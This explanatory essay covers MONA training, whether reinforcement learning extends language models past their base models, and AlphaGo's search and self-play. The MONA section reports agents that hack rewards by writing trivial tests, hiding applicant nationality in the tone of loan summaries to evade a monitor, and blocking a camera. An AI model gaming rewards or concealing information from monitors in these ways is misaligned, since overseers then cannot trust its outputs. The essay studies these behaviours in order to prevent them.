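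The designers gave the test score one-tenth the weight of the code score. Suppose that thorough tests score 0.95 and the code passes 60 percent of them, while trivial tests score 0.90 and the code passes them all. Under ordinary RL, the thorough tests earn a total of 0.095 + 0.60 = 0.695 and the trivial tests earn 0.090 + 1.00 = 1.090, so training favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, training favours the thorough tests, because the first step is judged only on the weighted test scores, 0.095 against 0.090.

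The actual runs followed this pattern. Over ten runs of each method, agents trained with ordinary RL earned higher measured reward by writing easy tests, but their code did badly on better tests that the designers had held back. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but better on the held-back ones.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since those are correct too. Lindner answered that the rating model probably somewhat preferred more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He considered the rating model a reasonable model of a person who can't judge tests perfectly but finds it strange to see the same one every time. The result depends on the overseer having at least this limited judgment.

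The second environment used invented loan applications. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, which a monitor penalised, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the correct answer matched nationality every time, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70 percent of the time. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to score higher than is possible without nationality, while almost never triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, its performance fell sharply. It had hidden the nationality in the tone of the summary. A Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 got a favourable account of her finances, but the same teacher described as English got a doubtful one. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score available without nationality, and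 changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The third environment was a grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. Each box earned 1 point and each step deducted 0.01. The designers wanted only one box pushed in, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole. An agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. An honest route of 20 steps would earn 0.80 points, while a hack of 50 steps would earn 1.50. Here the researchers took the approval from a policy they had trained to push in a single box. They also varied how many steps of future reward the agent could take into account, from one to about fifty. The agent behaved as intended when limited to one step, but learned to block the camera when it could consider enough steps.

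Adding random noise to the approval made the one-step agent less competent, so it needed to look further ahead to do the task well. It still worked well without cheating when it looked roughly five to fifteen steps ahead, by Lindner's estimate. He had expected noise to do more damage. Filan objected that random noise is a mild kind of error, and Lindner agreed. An overseer who always leaves out the homes behind the wall makes a systematic error, and looking a few steps further ahead won't correct it if the consequences come thirty years later. Lindner hoped people would correct such biases when someone pointed them out, but he left open how much damage systematic errors could do.

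### When outcomes leak into approval

The most direct evidence about ratings based on results comes from another version of the loan test, in which the researchers replaced the first-step rating with a trial. A fixed copy of a decision-making model read each summary and made a decision, and the quality of that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent was still optimised over a single step, but it learned to convey nationality through tone, and the fixed model responded to it. The agent didn't need to coordinate with its own later actions because the rating already reflected the result.

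Farquhar and colleagues rank sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is an overseer who imagines finishing the task himself and asks whether the action would help. This is restrictive because he must be able to carry out the rest of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect that he will often do better to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, since judging a plan is easier than executing one. He could also consult a research team or a prediction market. Running the plan in a simulator is riskier, and using the real outcome amounts to ordinary RL.

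Better forecasts can therefore make approval less safe. Traders in a prediction market might notice that summaries with a certain tone lead to high scores and bet accordingly. The overseer would see a high forecast without learning that nationality was behind it. Filan described this as a problem of partial knowledge. An overseer might reward cheating if they correctly foresee the high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score has no reason to reward the action, and one who also sees how the agent will get it will object to the cheating. Lindner agreed, but thought partial knowledge was less likely than the other two cases, except in arrangements like prediction markets.

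The flood adviser's overseer therefore needs to know how a result would come about as well as what it would be. A tool that reliably predicts high public satisfaction in year three would lead him to approve of the permit delay unless it also showed why people would be satisfied. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes to counter flattery. That may well help with a single misleading answer, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hindsight brings back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

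### How much ability MONA gives up

In theory, an agent trained with MONA can do better than the overseer whose judgement it learns from. Suppose the overseer's approval of each action accurately reflects how much reward he would go on to earn if he took over after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this approval will earn at least as much as the overseer does. It can earn more because, at each step, it can pick a better action than his instead of copying him. If the approval instead reflects perfect play after each action, the agent will play perfectly.

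Both results assume accurate approval, which an overseer with poor foresight can't supply. If he wrongly expects 2,000 homes to stand behind the wall, his approval rests on a false prediction and the guarantee no longer applies. The theorem does show that someone who judges positions accurately but chooses actions poorly can train an agent better than himself. Lindner thought this situation was common in research. He often sees a student's proposal and thinks that someone should definitely do it, though he would never have come up with it. He was optimistic that feedback of this kind could produce an agent much better at research than he is.

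Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary RL, almost by definition, because it does not optimise the total. In the loan test, MONA gave up the extra reward it could have earned by using nationality, which would have given the right answer every time, instead of legitimate information. The designers wanted that loss, but in other tasks the agent might lose an excellent strategy that the overseer doesn't understand.

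Letting the agent look further ahead would usually recover some ability, but it would also create more opportunities for hacking. A moderate increase in foresight can even make the agent's choices worse, because short-sighted advice can be right by luck. In a counterexample from *MONA*, one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, while another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that considers one step takes the first path and earns 91. An agent that considers two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91.

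### The argument against human prejudgement

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that training an agent on ratings people give before seeing an action's consequences limits its performance, because the agent can't discover a better strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. The paper accepts human feedback that measures a consequence, such as a person's report that a cake they ate tasted good, but judging the cake from its recipe would be prejudgement.

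Their examples of discovery would presumably include Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players at first but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move, because the foresight behind it surprised people. So the two sides largely agree that this limit exists, but disagree about when it is worth accepting.

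In Go, the reward is exactly what the designers want, so a strange move that wins is a good move. Farquhar and colleagues argue that when a reward may be wrong, a strange plan with a high score may be an excellent idea that nobody had thought of, or it may have moved into a situation where the score is no longer reliable. People often can't tell which. Limiting what the agent can learn keeps its plans within what the overseer understands. For the flood adviser, an incomprehensible plan that scores well on residents' satisfaction in year three might be brilliant, or it might just have hidden the new homes until year four.

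Despite this reply, the limit on the overseer's foresight still matters, because some actions work for reasons that take a very long time to discover. A developer who insists on understanding such actions first will lose ground to one who trains on results. An overseer could approve of these actions because similar ones have worked before, but he would then also approve of any that only appeared to work.

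Silver and Sutton's case is strongest where results arrive quickly and measure the right thing. For a thirty-year plan, they can remove the human judge only by waiting for the results or having something else forecast them, and they don't show that its forecast would be better than a person's. If they mean that human approval limits an agent to plans raters would think of themselves, they also seem to set the ceiling too low, since an overseer can approve of a plan once he follows the reasoning behind it. The ceiling still excludes plans whose merits he can't recognise even after the best available explanation.

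Farquhar and colleagues have shown, in environments designed to contain hacks, that the same ratings can produce a hack under ordinary RL and none under MONA. Lindner said in June 2025 that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them. They also didn't train an agent that far surpassed a human overseer. Filan suggested testing how far an agent could surpass its overseer by training a Go program with approval based only on the evaluations of a strong amateur, or of a program that plays like one.

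Filan thought that Move 37 might be less of an obstacle than it seems. Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and commentators found it unusual rather than foolish. Some opening moves discovered by programs look bad to people at first, but Filan said that people can often see their point by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that typically lasts around 200. Lindner called the proposed test a great experiment and thought that a team of experts debating each move might approve more surprising moves than a single player would.

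## How far reinforcement learning can move from a human starting point

When a computer can check the answer, the overseer's foresight no longer limits the score. In *RL with verifiable rewards*, a language model writes a solution to a problem, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not. The model can earn the reward with a method that no overseer would have approved in advance. But it normally begins as a base model trained on human text, so its first attempts look like things people would write, and RL can only reinforce what the model tries. The human starting point could therefore still limit how far the model can go.

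### A penalty for leaving the start

Many trainers penalise the model for drifting away from the base model, much as designers of some programs for the board game Diplomacy keep them close to human play. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give the objective that common algorithms optimise in one variant or another. For a single question, let π₀(a) be the probability that the base model gives answer a, π(a) the probability that the trained policy gives it, and r(a) the reward. Training looks for the policy whose answers have the highest average value of

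r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The number β scales the penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is zero for an answer that the policy gives as often as the base model did, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and about 6.9β for an answer that it gives a thousand times as often.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the average. The gain from adding a little probability to answer a is the derivative of the total, r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β, so this must come to the same number for every answer. Solving for π(a) gives

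π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, π*(a) is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β).

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the formula multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). If 1/β is 10, that factor is about 22,000. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts starts with odds of 1 to 999 and ends with odds of about 22 to 1, or a success rate of about 96 percent. With the same factor, a model that succeeds once in a billion attempts reaches a success rate of only about 0.002 percent.

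Trainers can loosen this limit by raising 1/β. At 1/β = 20.7, the one-in-a-billion model would end at 50 percent. Trainers can also update the reference model that the penalty uses. ProRL, a 2025 training method from Liu and colleagues, does this periodically. If the one-in-a-billion model reached its optimum at 1/β = 10 and then became the new π₀, a second round at the same 1/β would take it from 0.002 percent to about 33 percent.

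In practice, the penalty seems to matter less than the formula suggests. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) left the penalty out when they compared training algorithms, and tested it separately with a coefficient of 0.001. If that coefficient is β, the formula implies that training would multiply the odds of success by exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. But even without the penalty, their model got more than half of its training questions wrong on a first attempt, so something else must have held it back.

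### The first success has to happen by chance

The formula describes an ideal learner that knows the reward of every possible answer, whereas a real learner knows only the rewards of the answers it has tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this limits GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the most common algorithm in these studies. For each question, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm calculates each answer's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer then gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.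 If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Yue and colleagues compared algorithms using 2,000 training problems with eight answers to each, or 16,000 attempts per pass through the data. If every problem had the same chance of success, the two limits would compare as follows.

| Chance of success per attempt at the start | Best possible after training, with 1/β = 10 | Chance of any success in 16,000 attempts |
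|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.7% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Removing the penalty would raise every figure in the middle column to 100 percent but leave the right-hand column unchanged. A nearly correct solution doesn't help either. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that a reward for the final answer is zero at every earlier step, so a solution with one mistake in twenty steps scores the same as nonsense.

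Reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it almost never solves at first, if the model can practise the same skills on easier problems. Suppose a solution takes nine steps, and the base model gets each step right one time in ten. It then solves the whole problem once in a billion attempts, but one-step problems give it plenty of successes to learn from. If practice on those raises its accuracy to 90 percent per step, it will solve the nine-step problem about 39 percent of the time, without having seen a nine-step success during training.

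### Sharpening or expansion

Researchers test whether RL adds new abilities by giving a model many attempts at each question, both before and after training. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a pass@1 of 0.1 percent on a question therefore has a pass@1,000 of about 63 percent.

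Using pass@k instead of pass@1 can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a base model solves each of two questions 5 percent of the time, and after RL it solves the first 90 percent of the time but never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 percent, but its pass@100 falls from over 99 percent to 50 percent because it can no longer solve the second question.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RL in mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than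 the RL model did. In a separate training run, the share of training questions solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and had added no new kinds of reasoning.

Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right number about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions the models rarely solved. For 24 of 25 such school word problems, the base model produced at least one valid derivation. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since code has to pass every test.

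The losses are odd if the formula describes training well, because it raises the odds of success on every question by the same factor, which should increase pass@k for every k. Real training adjusts one network for all questions at once, using a small sample of answers, and a change that helps with one question can hurt another. This probably explains more of the loss than the penalty does. Yue and colleagues' run with a small penalty had about the same pass@1 as the run without one, but a much lower pass@128.

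Liu and colleagues had reported that ProRL expanded the range of problems a model could solve. They ran RL for much longer than usual, with measures to keep the model exploring, and argued that RL can add a good deal in areas where the base model has had little training. Their starting model had already learned from solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1, so it was not a plain base model. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, later tested the released ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question.

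In the October 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues found that the second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Chance alone would cause some of these changes, because a model may solve a question once in 8,000 attempts and not at all in the next 8,000. But chance would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses. Most of the gains were outside mathematics, and on three types of puzzle an earlier ProRL model still led the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested.

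ProRL still greatly improved single-attempt success on hard graph-colouring problems, from 12 to 96 percent, although both the starting model and the ProRL model solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model had a success rate of 28 percent with one attempt, compared with 4 percent for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model did better, at 40 percent compared with 30.

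### Training at the edge of ability

People outside the developer could not fully inspect the original training data of the models in these studies, so an ability that seemed new might already have been in the data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They used arithmetic word problems, set in places such as zoos and schools, and controlled how many operations each one needed. They trained small models with 100 million parameters on problems of 2 to 10 operations, then applied RL to problems from different ranges. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

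On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. On longer problems, RL raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. Training on these problems also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that RL adds ability when the original training has left room for improvement and the RL problems are at the "edge of competence", meaning hard for the model but not out of reach.

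This explanation of the dispute is convincing, at least for problems built from steps the model already knows. Yue and colleagues mostly tested school and competition mathematics, which base models have seen in large amounts, while ProRL's clearest gains were on unusual puzzles. The explanation also fits the nine-step example, in which success on easier problems makes harder ones reachable.

RL still needed some relevant earlier training to build on. In another experiment, the models' original training data included one setting mostly or only in very short problems. When those problems made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the data, RL failed to carry over skills from the familiar setting. At 1 percent, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Small amounts of human text about a subject may therefore matter a great deal. But the experiment used simple arithmetic and tiny models, so the 1 percent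 figure may not hold elsewhere.

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues tried to help models with questions on which every attempt failed. In each of three training rounds, they had the model attempt each question 256 times, then chose ten questions that it rarely solved and ten that it never solved. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these questions before applying RL. They measured pass@256, the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts, on three mathematics tests. Across five models, it rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5, so a few dozen worked solutions apparently made a big difference.

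But the teacher supplied the first successes, so this isn't evidence that RL can find them alone. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every k they tested. These methods work well when a teacher can already solve the problem. Training a model to go beyond every available teacher requires another source of first successes.

### What RL changes in the answers

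In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues tracked patterns of activity inside a model with 1.5 billion parameters to study how RL improves its answers. After a short period of RL, the patterns that had grown most corresponded to formatting, such as breaks between steps and the marks around a final answer. Adding these patterns to the base model's activity, without training it, recovered around 80 percent of RL's gain by their estimate. Much of that gain came from presenting answers in the form the grader expected, and accuracy changed much less when they ignored formatting.

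Du and colleagues also took 29 school word problems that another small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The model from before RL solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Its single attempts succeeded 23.5 percent of the time on average, so these problems were never far beyond its ability. Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which they count as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

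If RL only makes a model's likely answers more likely, a different way of sampling should have the same effect without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from a version of the base model that raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and then rescales. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method nearly matched RL on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and beat it on a programming test that the RL model wasn't trained for.

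Karan and Du's method favours answers that are already likely under the base model, whereas the sharpening in the penalised formula favours correct ones. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.001 and a popular wrong one has 0.2, the method raises the wrong answer from 200 times as likely as the correct one to 1.6 billion times as likely. It should therefore do well when the base model is usually right, and badly on problems where the base model rarely succeeds.

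Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a paper from October, found roughly this. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with RL, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent, while the sampling method gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. (It also produced more repetitive and unfinished answers, so rare successes may not be the whole reason.)

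They then let the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' first choices for the next word or part of a word differed, they used the RL model's choice. The RL model supplied only about 4 percent of the text, but pass@1 rose to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of RL's gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model did, recovered 35 percent of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate how the RL model checks itself, cut its accuracy to 4.5 percent. Choosing when to pause and check apparently matters more than the words used.

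In a separate, larger run, Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that the mixture of the two models did better than either model alone when given more attempts.

| Success rate on 120 AIME problems | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with about 4% of its text from the RL model | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

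So the RL model had learned useful choices that its pass@256 didn't reflect, because its answers had become less varied. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that the mixture's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance, and that the result doesn't establish that RL created solutions the base model could never have produced. But the result does make pass@k a less decisive test than both sides of the dispute had assumed.

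### Better than the base model, or better than people

Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right, RL could produce a system that exceeds every person. A base model is trained on more text than anyone could read, and it may combine that material into a solution once in 1,000 attempts. If no person would find that solution in a lifetime, a model that finds it 96 percent of the time exceeds people while staying within the base model's range. RL can also take a model beyond its original range without making it better than people. The 100-million-parameter models learned to solve arithmetic problems that had been beyond them but that a patient schoolchild could solve.

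The argument that a human starting point limits RL to human ability assumes that the base model's rare answers are no better than what people can do. The pass@k experiments don't support that assumption.

The flood adviser shows how useful this could be. If the base model mentions the 1,500 extra homes in 1 percent of its reports, RL with 1/β = 10 and a reward for mentioning them would raise the rate to 99.6 percent. Karan and Du's method, like low-temperature sampling, would remove the mentions. But an overseer who overlooks the homes won't reward the model for mentioning them, and the floods come too late to provide a training signal. Researchers have tried RL on forecasts of events that resolve much sooner, though a model that learns to predict next month's news may not learn much about river towns thirty years from now.

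### Open problems in mathematics

A computer can check any proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, even if no person could have found it. This makes unsolved problems a good test of whether AI systems can exceed people.

Such a test can easily mislead. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The model had done useful work by finding solutions that people had already published in papers Bloom didn't know about.

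In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built a more careful test for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models had no internet access but could search a stored collection of older papers and use mathematical software. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

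Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported on 1 September that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five. These attempts cost over $220,000, and Adamczewski and Bloom don't count them towards its score.

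One of the five was a question Erdős first asked in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough sets, the largest number can be below any chosen fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had worked on the question for decades without finding a counterexample.

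By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of its 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI's own runs are better evidence of how often a model succeeds, because Epoch AI reports failures and costs as well as solutions.

These results are strong evidence that an AI system with a human starting point can solve problems that people have tried and failed to solve. A model could still have found an overlooked paper, since "open" only means that nobody involved knew of a solution, but this is much less likely for famous problems than for the obscure ones in the 2025 episode. Adamczewski and Bloom are more cautious about originality. A small change to a known method can solve even a famous problem if everyone had missed it, and experts need time to judge whether a proof contains a significant new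 idea.

The results are much weaker evidence about RL. Epoch AI tested finished systems, whose ability may come from their original training, from RL, or from the hours they spent trying ideas and checking them in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the problems in all six of its attempts. The base model might have solved it once in 10,000 attempts, with RL making it reliable, or it might never have solved it. Finding out which is true would require running the base model many times with the same tools. At $300 an attempt, 1,000 attempts at a single problem would cost up to $300,000. Even if the base model failed every time, the reason might only be that it is bad at using the tools.

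Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Each model received an exact statement to prove or disprove. The flood adviser gets no such statement and would have to think to ask what people will build behind the wall.

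## Search and self-play in games

Before choosing a move, a Go program can play it in a copy of the game, play some replies, and look at the result. Trying possible actions and their continuations in a model of the world before choosing is called *search*. In *self-play*, a program plays both sides of the game and learns from the results. Together, search and self-play have produced the clearest examples of machines that can predict consequences further ahead than the people whose games they started from.

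### Why one step of lookahead helps

Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, describe planning as two alternating steps. The first evaluates a policy π. Let q_π(s, a) be the average total reward from taking action a in situation s and following π from then on. The second step improves the policy. A new policy π′ takes, in each situation, the action with the highest q_π. The policy improvement theorem states that

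q_π′(s, a) ≥ q_π(s, a) for every situation s and action a

with equality everywhere only if π was already as good as possible. To see why, replace only the first action with the best one and follow π afterwards. This can't do worse than π. Then do the same in the next situation, and the next, until the game ends. No replacement ever lowers the total.

A one-player game with two moves shows how repeated lookahead can improve a policy. The player first goes left or right. On the left, one of the three possible second moves wins (1 point) and the other two lose (0 points). On the right, every second move draws (half a point). A weak policy picks each move at random. Going left is then worth 0.33 on average and going right 0.5, so the policy averages 0.42. With one step of lookahead, the player goes right and scores 0.5. The player would also now pick the winning move after going left, which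 raises the value of going left to 1 at the next evaluation. After a second round of lookahead, the player therefore goes left and scores 1.

The player improved using only the rules and the final score, without being shown the winning move. In a finite game, repeated rounds of improvement reach the best policy from any starting policy, so training could have started from a policy copied from people just as well as from a random one.

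The theorem assumes that the values are right. If a bad evaluation put the left side at 0.4 after the second round, the next improvement step would send the player right again and halve the score. Exact values also can't be computed in Go, because the full tree of play is too large. The board has 361 points and a game lasts about 300 moves, so Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo and explained it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (episode *Eric Jang*), puts the tree at around 361³⁰⁰ lines of play, a number with 768 digits.

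### Monte Carlo tree search

Programs therefore build only a small part of the tree. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero does this. A neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The search then runs many short simulations from the current position, each with the same four steps.

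The first is selection. At each position s, the simulation follows the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to the moves at s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the average value found so far after the move, P is its prior, N counts how often simulations have tried it, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.95, 99 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a prior of 0.05, one visit and a value of −0.05. A scores 0.10 + 0.95 × 10/100 = 0.195, and B scores −0.05 + 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.20. The next simulation tries B, although the network thought little of it and its only result so far was poor.

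When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds the position (expansion) and runs the network on it once (evaluation). Suppose the network gives the position a value of 0.75 for the player choosing between A and B. The last step backs this value up the path, adding one visit to each move and including the value in the move's average, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. B's average becomes 0.35 and its score about 0.52, so the search continues exploring B. If the value had been −0.75, B's score would have dropped to −0.23 and the search would have returned to A.

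AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then chose its move according to the visit counts. If the network initially gave move B a probability of 5 percent, but the search visited B 1,200 times and move A 400 times, the search would raise B's probability to 75 percent.

Training closes that gap. It adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

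plus a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. Here v is the network's value for the position, z is +1 or −1 depending on who eventually won, p(a) is the prior, and π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave each move. The second part is the logarithmic loss from imitation learning, with the search in the place of the human demonstrator. Training one fast model to reproduce the output of a slow process is *distillation*. The next search starts from better priors and values, so its recommendations improve again, and the network goes on chasing them.

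Search gives a much richer training signal than a reward for a whole answer, because it supplies a target for every position, including those in games the player lost. Jang imagines two equal players who play 100 games of 300 moves each, where one exceptional move decides one game. Rewarding every move of every winner gives that move the same reward as thousands of ordinary ones.

If the network gives a good move a very low prior probability, the search can still miss it, much as a base model may never produce its first success. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the priors at the root of each search during self-play, with a weight of one quarter. The noise is uneven, so each search explores a few moves to which the network had given low priors.

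### From human games to none

AlphaGo's designers developed this method in stages. The version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 had a policy network trained first to predict human experts' moves and then refined by RL. A separate value network learned to predict who would win when the policy network played itself. In the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, the value network instead learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself, over several rounds. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used nearly all of the method described above but still started from human games.

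AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A second run trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the larger network against its predecessors at five seconds a move, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

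| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | No | 5,185 |

The first and last rows use the same network. Search adds 2,130 points, which under the rating formula means odds of over 200,000 to 1, far higher than the evaluation games could have measured directly. Distillation had also moved a great deal of lookahead into the network, so even when it plays its top-ranked move without search, its rating is close to that of the program that beat the European champion with search and 176 graphics processors.

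AlphaGo Master is the most relevant system to the question of whether training that starts from humans can exceed human foresight. It first learned from human games and then far surpassed human players, so starting from human play did not limit it to human foresight. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat Master 89–11, but Master also used hand-designed features, so the result doesn't show whether the human games held Master back.

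Silver and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using two networks of the same design. They trained one to predict moves in a collection of human games and the other through three days of self-play, then tested both on games between professionals. The human-trained network predicted the professionals' moves more often, 54.3 percent of the time against 49.0, but the self-trained network predicted the winners better. Its mean squared error was 0.177, against 0.207 for the human-trained network, on a scale where calling every position even would give 0.25. (One sentence in the paper reverses the outcome comparison, but the table of errors is clear.) With search added, the self-trained player overtook the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training.

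AlphaGo Zero's network was worse than the human-trained network at predicting experts' moves but better at predicting the outcomes of games. The better outcome predictions may be partly due to how the human-trained network was trained, since it learned from amateurs' games and its training gave outcomes only a hundredth of the usual weight. Still, greater speed and fewer careless mistakes can't explain everything AlphaGo Zero did. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It also learned to read "ladders", long chains of forced captures, only late in training, although human beginners learn about them in their first lessons. This suggests that it didn't learn Go in the order that people do.

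### A learned judgement of distant consequences

Go is scored only at the end of the game, so the result of an opening move may not be known until 250 moves later. The value network learns to predict that result from positions paired with the eventual winner. If Black wins 620 of 1,000 games that pass through very similar positions, the network minimizes its squared error by predicting Black's average result, which is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. A search that reaches such a position can then use 0.24 instead of playing the game to the end.

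Jang compares this to the way strong players resign dozens of moves before the end because they can tell from the board how the game will go. The overseer's approval is similar, since it also replaces a distant outcome with a forecast. But finished games keep correcting the value network, while an overseer who has counted 2,000 homes gets no correction until the wall fails.

Finished games correct the value network's errors, but Jang describes programs that resign so early and so often that their training data no longer contains endings. The value network then becomes inaccurate on late positions. Search carries those errors back to earlier positions and can recommend worse moves than the policy alone would have played. His remedy is to make the program finish some of its games, perhaps one in ten. The 2016 version of AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick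 game played to the end from the same position. AlphaGo Zero did not use these quick games, so its value network was evidently reliable enough without them.

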